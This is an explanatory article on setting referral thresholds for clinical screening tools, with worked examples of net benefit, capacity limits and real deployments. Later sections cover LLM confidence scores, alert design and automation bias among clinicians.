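A tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on the score at which the clinic starts referring patients. Many developers leave that score at 0.5 because it is their software's default, but at that setting a tool can miss most cases when the condition is uncommon. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a model on US survey data to recognise people who had ever misused prescription opioids, about 12% of the sample. At 0.5 it classified 86.7% of people correctly, slightly fewer than the roughly 88% it would have got right by flagging nobody, and it missed 61.5% of those who had misused opioids.

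It is better to base the referral threshold on what happens to patients than to have software find the score that produces the fewest errors, as some developers do. Minimizing the number of errors treats a missed case and a needless referral as equally bad, and few clinicians would agree that they are.

### From consequences to a probability

Suppose a patient has the condition with probability p. Call the benefit of a needed referral B and the harm of a needless one H. Referring many patients like this one brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H, so the clinic should refer when

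p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B).

If the benefit of a needed referral (B) is nine times the harm of a needless one (H), then B = 9 × H and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. This is the risk of a patient exactly at the threshold. Most flagged patients have a higher risk, so the PPV will normally be above 10%.

The benefit, B, depends on what the clinic can do for a patient who has the condition. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Its expected benefit and harm are equal for a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, this threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, if a diagnosis leads to no useful action,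 B is close to zero and hardly any referral is worth making.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for needless surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces this risk by 80 percentage points (95 − 15), and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 6%. At 6%, the model missed 2% of cancers and had a specificity of 61%. The threshold with the fewest total errors was 31%, where specificity rose to 85% but the model missed 12% of cancers.

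Those inputs are rough estimates, and measuring benefit by a different outcome can change the threshold considerably. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that selects hospital patients for a conversation about their wishes for future care, and valued the conversations by their effect on health spending. On their figures, a needed conversation saves about $8,500 and a needless one costs about $3,300, so the formula gives a threshold of 28%. They acknowledge that saving money is not the purpose of these conversations. A patient who values having the conversation would want a much lower threshold.

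The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a clinic has a threshold, it can combine true and false flags into one number:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients screened and p is now the threshold. The last term, p ÷ (1 − p), is the weight of one needless referral relative to one needed one. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9.

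For the clinic with 10,000 patients, 425 true flags and 950 false ones, the net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.0425 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or 0.032. That is as good as finding 320 patients with the condition and referring nobody needlessly. Referring nobody gives a net benefit of zero, while referring all 10,000 patients gives 0.05 − 0.95 ÷ 9, or −0.056, so referring everyone would do more harm than good.

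People disagree about the right threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit against a range of thresholds. This plot, called a decision curve, has separate lines for using the model, referring everyone and referring nobody. The table gives some points on these lines for the same 1,375 flags.

| Threshold | Needless referrals worth one needed referral | Tool | Refer everyone | Refer nobody |
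|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.032 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.019 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.021 | −0.583 | 0 |

The tool is the best of the three options at any threshold between 0.9% and 31%. The upper limit is its PPV, the average risk among flagged patients. A clinic with a higher threshold would not want to see them as a group. The lower limit is the risk among unflagged patients, 75 in 8,625. A clinic willing to refer people at even lower risk does better to see everyone. These limits can be calculated this way for any tool that gives only a yes-or-no result. With a model that returns a probability, the threshold determines which patients are flagged, so they have to be recounted at each threshold.

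Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest net benefit across the range of thresholds that reasonable people would accept. In their invented example of prostate biopsy, they plot net benefit only up to a threshold of 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy.

Published decision curves often leave out ordinary care. Clinicians already find some cases without a tool, so comparing the tool with "refer nobody" overstates what it adds. Suppose the clinic's doctors, without the tool, would refer 200 of the 500 patients with the condition and 95 of those without it. Their net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 0.019, so the tool's advantage would be 0.032 over referring nobody but only 0.013 over ordinary care.

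### When the clinic cannot assess everyone

The test plan in the previous section allowed for eight assessments each working day, enough for 1,375 flags over a year. If the clinic can assess only 600 patients a year, it could raise the threshold until the tool flags 585, which gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. The table compares this option with three alternatives, all valued at the original exchange rate of nine to one.

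| Option | Assessments | Cases found | Cases missed | Needless assessments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff and assess all 1,375 | 1,375 | 425 | 75 | 950 | 0.032 |
| Raise the threshold | 585 | 300 | 200 | 285 | 0.027 |
| Keep the threshold and assess 600 in order of arrival | 600 | 185 | 315 | 415 | 0.014 |
| Give all 1,375 a cheap second test first | 573 | 383 | 117 | 190 | 0.036, before the cost of the second test |

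Assessing patients in order of arrival is the worst option, and it happens by default when a clinic starts using a tool and lets the waiting list grow. Raising the threshold does far less harm. But the 790 patients who are no longer flagged include 125 with the condition, or 16%, and the clinic had decided that a 10% risk justified an assessment. The reason for the higher threshold is a shortage of staff, and the clinic should say so instead of telling these patients that their risk is low.

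With more staff, the clinic would find those 125 people but also carry out 665 needless assessments. That is 5.3 for each case found, fewer than the nine the clinic said it would accept. A manager can compare the 5.3 with the cost of another nurse.

The second test in the table is a short telephone memory questionnaire that detects 90% of flagged patients with the condition and clears 80% of the others. It does better than even full staffing because it removes most of the false flags. But it has to be this accurate among flagged patients, and someone who is depressed or hard of hearing may have worrying notes and also do badly on a telephone test. If the test cleared only 60% of falsely flagged patients, 763 people would still need an assessment, and the clinic would be over its limit again.

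In hospital, capacity can disappear from one day to the next. Jung and colleagues used a model based on structured data to simulate 5,000 days on a ward with about nine admissions a day. If staff could hold one conversation about future care each day, the ward achieved just under half the benefit it would have had with no limit. With five a day, it achieved nearly all the benefit. With a limit of three a day, some refusals and some patients going home too soon, the benefit fell to about two-thirds. Adding an outpatient service that reached half of the patients missed in hospital raised it to 76%. At every starting capacity, adding such a service increased the benefit more than adding one daily slot on the ward.

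The simulation is probably too optimistic about capacity, because it limited only the number of correctly flagged patients, while on a real ward false flags use up the same slots. It also used just 178 admissions, with one nurse's judgement as the reference standard. Still, it is reasonable to conclude from it that if patients can wait, a clinic may gain more from a way to reach them later than from a higher threshold.

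*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for calculating in advance the realised net benefit, which is the benefit that remains when capacity is limited. It distinguishes an absolute limit, such as three free intensive care beds, from one that staff can relax, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Relaxing the limit recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm. A screening clinic with expensive evening appointments could similarly use a higher threshold for those.

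### Thresholds in Wisconsin, Nashville and California

The University of Wisconsin's opioid screener, which reads notes, uses a threshold of 0.05 that was chosen at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. In *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 16,917 hospital stays at Rush from 2020. They tried several statistical rules, including one that picks the point where sensitivity and specificity are closest, and settled on 0.05 after recalibrating the model. Sensitivity for opioid misuse was 87%, specificity 99% and PPV 76%. The Wisconsin addiction service accepted a forecast of 26 alerts per 1,000 patients based on these figures.

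By the formula, a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless consultations for each needed one. That trade-off may well be right for a condition that kills people, but the statistical rules did not include it. A threshold chosen after recalibration in Chicago keeps its meaning in Wisconsin only if the scores are also calibrated there.

The forecast was too high for flagged stays and too low for alerts. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) covers eight months of 2023 and about 17,600 hospital stays. The screener flagged 157 of them, or 9 per 1,000, a third of the number expected. The forecast had counted each flagged patient as one alert, but the alert came back each time somebody opened the chart. The flagged stays therefore produced 4,328 alerts, or 246 per 1,000 hospital stays, with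 a median of ten per flagged stay.

The low number of flags may mean that the screener missed many patients who misused opioids. If the prevalence was 3%, as the team had expected, around 530 of these inpatients misused opioids, and the screener found at most 30% of them even if every flag was correct. But misuse may have been rarer than expected. The team also excluded some patients from the alert, which may have reduced the number of flags. Checking a sample of unflagged patients would show which explanation is right.

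Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model based on structured data to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its threshold is 2% in clinics that do not routinely ask every patient about suicide and 3% in those that do. According to Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, the team chose the value above which every prediction fell into the highest-risk tier. Apart from this stated reason, a higher threshold makes sense where staff already ask everyone, because they will find many of the patients at risk without the model and each flag adds less.

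The tiers come from *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a silent test with 115,905 predictions. In settings without universal screening, the top tier contained 10% of the predictions and half of the suicide attempts. The model gave these patients a risk of 2% to 24%, but only 0.45% of these predictions, or one in 225, preceded an attempt. If the 2% threshold were a true risk, there would be at most 49 needless assessments for each attempt, but the table shows 224. The ratio is much better for suicidal thoughts, which are far more common, so the threshold is easier to defend if a referral that finds suicidal thoughts counts as needed.

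In settings with universal screening, the risk tiers hardly separated patients. Ten attempts followed 3,166 predictions between 1.5% and 1.9%, and seven followed 3,155 above 4%. These numbers are small, but they give little support for a 3% threshold.

Vanderbilt's workload forecast was close. The silent test suggested about 30 flagged patients a week in the neurology clinics where the team later ran a trial, and the actual number was about 23, or 8% of visits.

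Kaiser Permanente Northern California looked at workload first. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) applied another structured-data model to 1.4 million mental health visits and counted how many would trigger an alert at three percentile thresholds. A patient at the 95th percentile scores higher than 95% of the comparison group.

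| Threshold | Median visits with an alert per weekday, whole region |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 162 |
| 99th percentile | 14 |
| 99.5th percentile | 4 |

At the 95th percentile, sensitivity was 41% and PPV was 6.4%. When the researchers counted only each patient's first visit, the median fell from 162 to 2, so nearly all the work came from patients who attended repeatedly. Alerting only at first visits would miss anyone whose risk rises later, but a rule against repeating an alert within about a month could save a lot of time.

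The counts do not fit the percentile labels. With about 5,400 visits each weekday, the top 5% should be about 270 visits, the top 1% about 54 and the top 0.5% about 27. The percentiles may come from the health systems where the model was built. If so, they do not mark the same share of Kaiser's patients. A clinic that uses a percentile to control its workload has to calculate that percentile from its own recent scores.

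A percentile also doesn't show whether a referral is worthwhile. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, the top 1% of scores had a PPV of 30% but included only 4.6% of the patients who got worse. The top 20% included 45% of them, with a PPV of 14%. Choosing between these thresholds still requires judging the consequences of each.

### Confidence scores from an LLM

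An ordinary classifier produces a probability for each patient, whereas an LLM produces text, even when prompted for a confidence level. A referral threshold needs a number that is higher for patients who are more likely to have the condition, and an LLM's "90% confident" may not meet that requirement.

A referral threshold cannot separate patients who all have the same score, and recalibration cannot fix that. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, from June 2026, describes an extreme case with X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and the stated confidence of all three models tested ranked the images no better than chance. These models date from 2024 and the task was reading images, so newer models may do better with notes.

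It can help to use the probability that the model assigns internally to the word "yes" or "no" when it answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a 2025 study with 2,487 questions from US medical examinations, found that these probabilities were better calibrated overall than the confidence the models stated. Small models were the worst calibrated. Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind the Mass General Brigham tool, had an average calibration error of more than 20 percentage points, while GPT-4o's was below 10. The study measured how well the probabilities matched the chance that an answer was right, which is not quite the same as the chance that a patient is ill.

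A clinic that wants to set a threshold on an LLM's score should check that the score ranks its patients usefully, then fit a curve that converts scores to observed risks, and test that curve on other patients. If the clinic wants to refer patients at a 10% risk, and that risk might turn out to correspond to a stated confidence of 70, the threshold would be 70. The patients used to fit the curve should resemble those the clinic will screen. A score that corresponds to a 50% risk in a sample where half the patients are ill corresponds to about a 5% risk in a clinic where 5% are ill, even if the patients are otherwise alike. If the LLM returns only 60, 70, 80 or 90, lowering the threshold by one step may double the number of patients flagged.

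### A "maybe" tier

Some tools have two thresholds, with a middle group between them. In the Stanford study described in the previous section, physicians accepted 63% of the strongly flagged patients for whom they gave an answer, 23% of those marked "Maybe" and 3% of those marked negative. The middle category picked out patients with an intermediate chance of needing the service.

A middle tier is useful if it leads to a different and less burdensome action. A phone call does less harm than a full assessment, so the formula gives it a lower threshold. The invented clinic could send its 585 highest-risk patients straight to an assessment and telephone only the 790 in the middle. With the same questionnaire as before, it would find about 412 cases and make 585 fewer calls than if it telephoned everyone flagged. But it would need about 830 assessments, so this plan suits a clinic with too few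 telephone staff and room for more appointments.

A "maybe" tier with no assigned action leaves the decision to whoever reads the screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a September 2026 review, recommends giving each tier a named owner and a set of actions, then auditing whether staff complete them. Wynants and colleagues add that any grouping loses information, since patients with predicted risks of 11% and 29% may get the same label. Showing the probability beside the label avoids this loss, provided the probability is calibrated.

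Researchers also have to decide in advance how to count the middle group, since leaving it out usually flatters the tool.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A single threshold may miss more cases in one group of patients than in another. Lowering the threshold for that group would catch more of its cases, and the argument for doing so is strongest when the model underestimates the group's risk. In Vanderbilt's silent test, one in 176 top-tier predictions for Black patients preceded a suicide attempt, compared with one in 373 for White patients. Black patients in the top tier were apparently at about twice the risk, so a shared threshold probably excluded some Black patients who were in more danger than White patients it flagged. But only 18 Black patients in the study attempted suicide, so a threshold based on so few people could easily be wrong.

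Recalibrating the model for each group is usually better than setting separate thresholds, because one threshold then stands for the same true risk in everyone. If the scores are already well calibrated, lowering the threshold for one group from 10% to 6% brings in people whom the clinic would not refer if they belonged to another group. It also lowers net benefit when the consequences are the same for both groups. Some people would accept that loss in order to miss an equal share of cases in each group, which is a defensible choice but a moral rather than a statistical one. Both approaches also require knowing each patient's group, and in Vanderbilt's later trial, race and ethnicity were unknown for 41% of patients.

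If clinicians overlook the condition more often in one group, the records understate that group's risk, and recalibrating the model against those records does not correct the error. A lower threshold may be justified for that group, but only direct assessment of some patients can show how much lower it should be.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks the patients in a group poorly by risk. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compares the Vanderbilt model with one from the Mental Health Research Network. To find half of the patients who attempted suicide within 90 days, staff would have to evaluate 177 people for each one found with the Vanderbilt model and 61 with the other. To find 35% of them, staff would have to evaluate 172 and 50 people for each one found, compared with 39 for the screening already in place. A clinic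 serving these patients would do better to change the model or keep its existing screening than to adjust the threshold.

Referral thresholds can reasonably differ between patients or clinics when the consequences of flagging a patient differ. For example, a frail patient may suffer more from an invasive test, and a clinic that already questions every patient gains less from a flag. Staff can explain these reasons to the patient.

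### Who decides, and what to write down

The clinic should choose the threshold, because the developer can report how the tool performs at many thresholds but does not know the clinic's waiting list or what its patients want. The group making the decision should include the clinicians who refer patients, those who carry out the assessments, patients, and a manager who can commit staff. Wynants and colleagues point out that physicians and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' view ultimately matters more. A statistician can turn the group's views into a threshold and show how many patients the tool would flag and how many cases it would miss.

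People find it hard to put a number on harm, so it helps to ask how many needless assessments they would accept to find one case, or to describe patients with different risks and ask at what risk their decision would change. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk were 20% but not if it were lower. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Answers will vary from person to person, and it is worth keeping the full range.

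A vague reason for choosing a threshold is hard to check. *Preparing for the bedside*, about a model for depression after childbirth, explains that the developers kept the threshold below 50% because they assumed follow-up would do little harm. That reason is sensible, but it would justify a threshold of 5% as easily as one of 45%. The table shows a fuller record for the invented clinic, which has chosen the telephone test.

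| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Action after a flag | Telephone memory test within one week, then a full assessment if the result is poor |
| Judgement of consequences | One needed referral is worth nine needless ones; members' answers ranged from five to nineteen |
| Threshold | 10% calibrated risk, with the matching raw score and the version of the model |
| Evidence | The patients and dates behind the calibration, and results at 5%, 10% and 17% |
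| Expected workload | 1,375 telephone tests and about 573 assessments per 10,000 patients |
| Expected misses | About 117 of 500 cases, 75 of them never flagged |
| If capacity runs out | See patients in order of risk, and tell the manager when the wait passes two weeks |
| Repeated flags | One alert per patient in six months unless the risk doubles |
| Groups | Sensitivity and calibration in each group, and the reason for any separate threshold |
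| Approval | Names, date, and who may change the threshold |

If a lack of staff forces the clinic to use a referral threshold higher than 10%, it should record both thresholds. Otherwise, when it hires another nurse, staff may forget that the threshold was supposed to come down.

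## What clinicians do with a flagged patient

Suppose the tool flags a 74-year-old woman whose daughter says she repeats questions. Even a correct flag helps her only if someone notices it, reads the evidence, calls her, tests her memory and records the result.

### From the flag to a decision

If everyone who opens the patient's record sees the flag, each can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The clinic in this example therefore sends every flag to one nurse and names a deputy for when the nurse is away.

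| Step | Who does it | Time limit | What goes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the flag | Screening nurse or deputy | Two working days | Time of opening |
| Read the passage and the note around it | Same nurse | Same day | Accepted, or the reason for declining |
| Telephone memory test | Same nurse | One week after the flag | Score, or failed attempts to reach the patient |
| Full assessment | Doctor | Two weeks after the flag | Diagnosis, or none found |
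| Referral or treatment | Doctor and patient | At the assessment | What they decided |
| Chase flags with no decision | Practice manager | Every Monday | Number outstanding, and who has taken each one |

How soon a clinician must follow up on a flag depends on the condition. A memory problem can wait a week, but a high risk of suicide needs a faster response, so Vanderbilt's model computes its suicide risk score when the patient checks in, and the clinician can act on it during the visit.

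The tool should show the nurse the sentence that led to the flag, its date and author, and a link to the whole note. The nurse can then tell in seconds that "Repeats questions" is a good reason to call and "Mother had dementia" is not. If the screen shows only "Risk: 22%", the nurse must either search years of notes or trust the number. The tool should also show evidence against the flag, such as "Denies getting lost", because almost anyone can look ill if the nurse sees only the worrying sentences.

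In the first phone call, the nurse can truthfully tell the patient that a program picked out a remark in the patient's notes, and that about two in three people it flags do not have a memory disorder (at this clinic, 31% do). This is no longer true after a poor result on the telephone test, because about two in three people who reach the full assessment do have one. The nurse should also think before repeating the daughter's words, since the daughter may have spoken in confidence.

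The doctor, like the assessors in a validation study, should score the memory test before looking at the tool's result.

Many flags will end without a referral, which is fine if the clinician records the reason. A short list of reasons is more useful than a free-text box because the clinic can count how often each is chosen. "Already diagnosed" points to a faulty exclusion rule and "passage is about a relative" to a reading error, while "patient declined" doesn't indicate a fault in the tool. Flags that nobody opens are easier to overlook because they produce no declined referral or missed appointment, so the manager counts them each week.

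### Pop-up or icon: the Vanderbilt trial

Walsh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two ways to show a suicide-risk flag in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Their model uses structured data but not clinical notes. The clinics had 7,732 encounters from August 2022 to February 2023. In 596 of them (8%), the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt at 2% or more, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these encounters to one of two alerts. One was a pop-up window that recommended an assessment. The other showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window.

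| | Pop-up | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of decisions to screen was about 11 times as high, a very large difference for a change in how the display looks. The paper describes this as an 18-fold higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio.

Clinicians decided to screen after 121 of the pop-ups, but 58 of those decisions had no assessment in the record. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have chosen to screen just to close the window. Even if every decision had led to an assessment, 42% would be low for a screening programme. If the invented clinic acted on 42% of its flags, regardless of who was ill, a tool with 85% sensitivity would lead to an assessment for only 36% of the patients with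 the condition, compared with the 40% its doctors would have referred without any tool.

A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable encounters. The rate with the icon was, surprisingly, lower. This is probably because the two figures were counted differently. The trial appears to include only assessments by clinicians who had also responded to the alert, while the earlier figure came from a search of all the notes. If so, the trial understates how much the pop-up improved on the previous year. Alternatively, because the trial randomised encounters, the same clinician could see both versions, and those who had got used to the pop-up may have taken its absence as a good sign.

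The trial could not show whether the alert prevents suicide attempts. Vanderbilt's earlier silent test found about one attempt per 225 predictions in the top risk tier. At that rate, 596 encounters would be followed by two or three attempts, far too few to compare the groups. The researchers found no attempts and no recorded episodes of suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after any of the encounters, so there is no sign yet that clinicians found anyone in danger through the extra assessments.

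### Alert fatigue

The lesson from Vanderbilt, to use pop-ups, holds only while clinicians still read them. Alert fatigue sets in when people have seen so many unhelpful alerts that they dismiss new ones unread. In the 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model, about 88% of alerts were false, according to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In the invented clinic where 1% of patients have the condition, only 8% of flags are correct, so there is a more than 40% chance that the next ten flags a clinician sees will all be false.

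Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, watched 12 hospital clinicians in New York use two versions of a reminder to prescribe a heart failure drug. The first version popped up when they tried to order blood tests. Clinicians noticed it but found it annoying, and one said that with many alerts "I just barely breeze right through it". The second version sat in a sidebar, and 7 of the 12 did not notice it until the researchers pointed it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up version, so they knew a reminder existed.

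Some clinicians, especially surgeons and those covering for a colleague, thought starting a heart drug was not their job and wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves while leaving it active for others. Residents who went through a checklist of all their patients at the end of the day preferred the sidebar. One proposed combining the sidebar with a pop-up that appears only if nobody has reviewed the checklist by the evening. These suggestions were sensible, but a laboratory study of twelve people can't show how often each would work on a ward.

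If people can dismiss an alert only for themselves, everyone may dismiss it. Each alert needs a named recipient who can hand it on only when someone else accepts it. The invented clinic's limit on repeated alerts would also help, since probably no one learned anything new from the tenth alert about the same hospital stay in Wisconsin.

For conditions that can wait a few days, a work list is probably better than a pop-up or an icon. A busy clinician may not notice an icon, whereas someone is assigned to work through a list, and a manager can see what is left on it. The Vanderbilt trial did not test a work list, so its 4% figure does not show how well one would work. Pop-ups make more sense when the clinician has to act while the patient is in the room.

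### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians can also rely too much on a tool, following its output even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

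A trial with written cases had a similar result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given the unaltered recommendations, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%. Because their other three recommendations were unaltered, their scores on the three cases with errors were probably lower by about twice the average difference, or more than 20 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the LLM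 at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that a training course is not sufficient protection. It could not measure whether training helps, because everyone had received it and, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that physicians benefit more from an LLM when they also receive training.

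In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a computer.

A screening flag differs from the advice in these studies because it prompts an assessment rather than a diagnosis. Following a wrong flag usually leads to just one unnecessary appointment. Automation bias is more dangerous at the full assessment, where knowing about the flag can lead a clinician to make a diagnosis from an ambiguous test result.

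### Whether explanations help

Many developers hope that clinicians will catch errors if the tool's output comes with an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI help, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats.

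| Format | LLM's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | How often radiologists gave the LLM's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

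Radiologists repeated the LLM's wrong diagnosis about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only the answer (last column). This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. The gain from the step-by-step format must have come mostly from cases where the LLM was right, which were somewhat more common in that format. The format still had an advantage after adjustment for the LLM's correctness, so the explanations may have persuaded radiologists to accept correct answers. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong.

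The result for the ranked list is more worrying. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in most cases, although one would expect a list of alternatives to encourage second thoughts. The study counted any match, so some radiologists may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. A screening tool that lists possible conditions in order of likelihood could also lead clinicians to accept a wrong first suggestion.

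Other studies give little reason to rely on explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, from November 2025, adding explanations to a model's predictions did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it, although their confidence rose. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, looked at four commonly studied influences. Whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand had more consistent effects than explanations or the clinician's expertise.

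*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (October 2025) is the closest of these studies to a note-based tool, since its LLMs suggested diagnoses from the text of admission records. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and having the LLM reason further did not restore it.

All of this concerns explanations that an LLM writes about its own answer. A verbatim quotation is different because the nurse can look it up in the note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to verify. This is a good reason to show "repeats questions" with a link to the letter instead of a fluent paragraph about cognitive decline. Current models make fewer mistakes than the older ones in these trials, but people who rarely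 see an error may be less prepared to notice one.

### Patients the tool does not flag

A missing flag can mislead clinicians too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI, and the same 60 with AI six weeks later, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at these cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They handled false prompts much better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advises radiologists to search a scan just as thoroughly when the AI has marked nothing.

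The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the participants had a median of 14 years in the job and the drop is large. *MDEF-AI* proposes the name "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is well, and predicts that the problem will get worse as clinicians come to trust a tool more. This is a theory, but it is plausible because people have few reasons to keep looking when a tool is usually right.

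In the invented clinic, the tool misses 75 patients with the condition. If the doctors would normally notice 40% of them, they would find 30. If the missing flag reduced this by the same proportion as in the mammography study, they would find about 16. By this rough estimate, the doctors would miss 14 more of these patients. That is far fewer than the 225 additional cases the tool can find if staff follow up every flag, but these 14 are worse off because ordinary care would have caught them.

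The patient most at risk is one who complains about her memory three months after the tool did not flag her. Her doctor should examine her as if she had never been screened. Leaving green ticks and the words "low risk" off the display can help. A message such as "Screened 3 March, not flagged; this tool misses about one case in seven" shows that the software ran without suggesting that it ruled out a problem.

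### Whether a clinician in the loop makes the tool safe

Hospitals and developers often answer such worries by pointing out that a clinician reviews every result. There is some evidence for this. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* presents a 2026 randomised trial in which cardiologists reported that 6.5% of an LLM's responses contained clinically significant invented content. They caught most of it, and cardiologists with the LLM made fewer errors overall than cardiologists without it. (The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors that they did not notice.)

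In screening, reviewing "every result" usually means reviewing every flag. The nurse in the invented clinic reviews 1,375 flagged patients and can remove many of the 950 false flags. However, she cannot catch the 75 missed patients, because they are among the 8,625 people whose records nobody opens.

Even for flagged patients, a clinician's review is of little use unless the clinician has enough time, some information from outside the tool, the authority to disagree with it, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

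A nurse who reviews eight flags a day at fifteen minutes each needs two hours to do it. Unless someone takes two hours of other work off her schedule, she will approve flags after reading a single line.

A reviewer needs information independent of the tool, because someone who sees only the passages it selected can notice that it misread them but not that it missed something elsewhere. The reviewer needs to read the full note and, ideally, see the patient. Five minutes talking to a patient's daughter, for example, may settle a question that the score can't.

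Clinicians can lose the authority to disagree in practice even if nobody forbids it, for example if accepting a flag takes one click and declining it requires filling in a form. Sánchez cites a proposal that clinicians should record a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, and that the reason can't simply be that the computer produced it. This would make the effort more equal and should also discourage careless rejection, which is a real problem. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and 9% of their changes of mind were from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right.

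Feedback is the condition that clinics most easily neglect. A nurse who decides not to act on a flag will probably never hear if the patient is diagnosed with dementia a year later. Every few months, the clinic can send her a list of patients who have since been diagnosed, including those whose flags she declined and those the model did not flag. The list should include totals as well as memorable cases, because *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found reports of trust collapsing after clinicians saw errors, even when the tool was performing as expected. Clinicians also need totals to notice that a model performs poorly overall. Those who saw the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts one patient at a time could not judge its overall accuracy.

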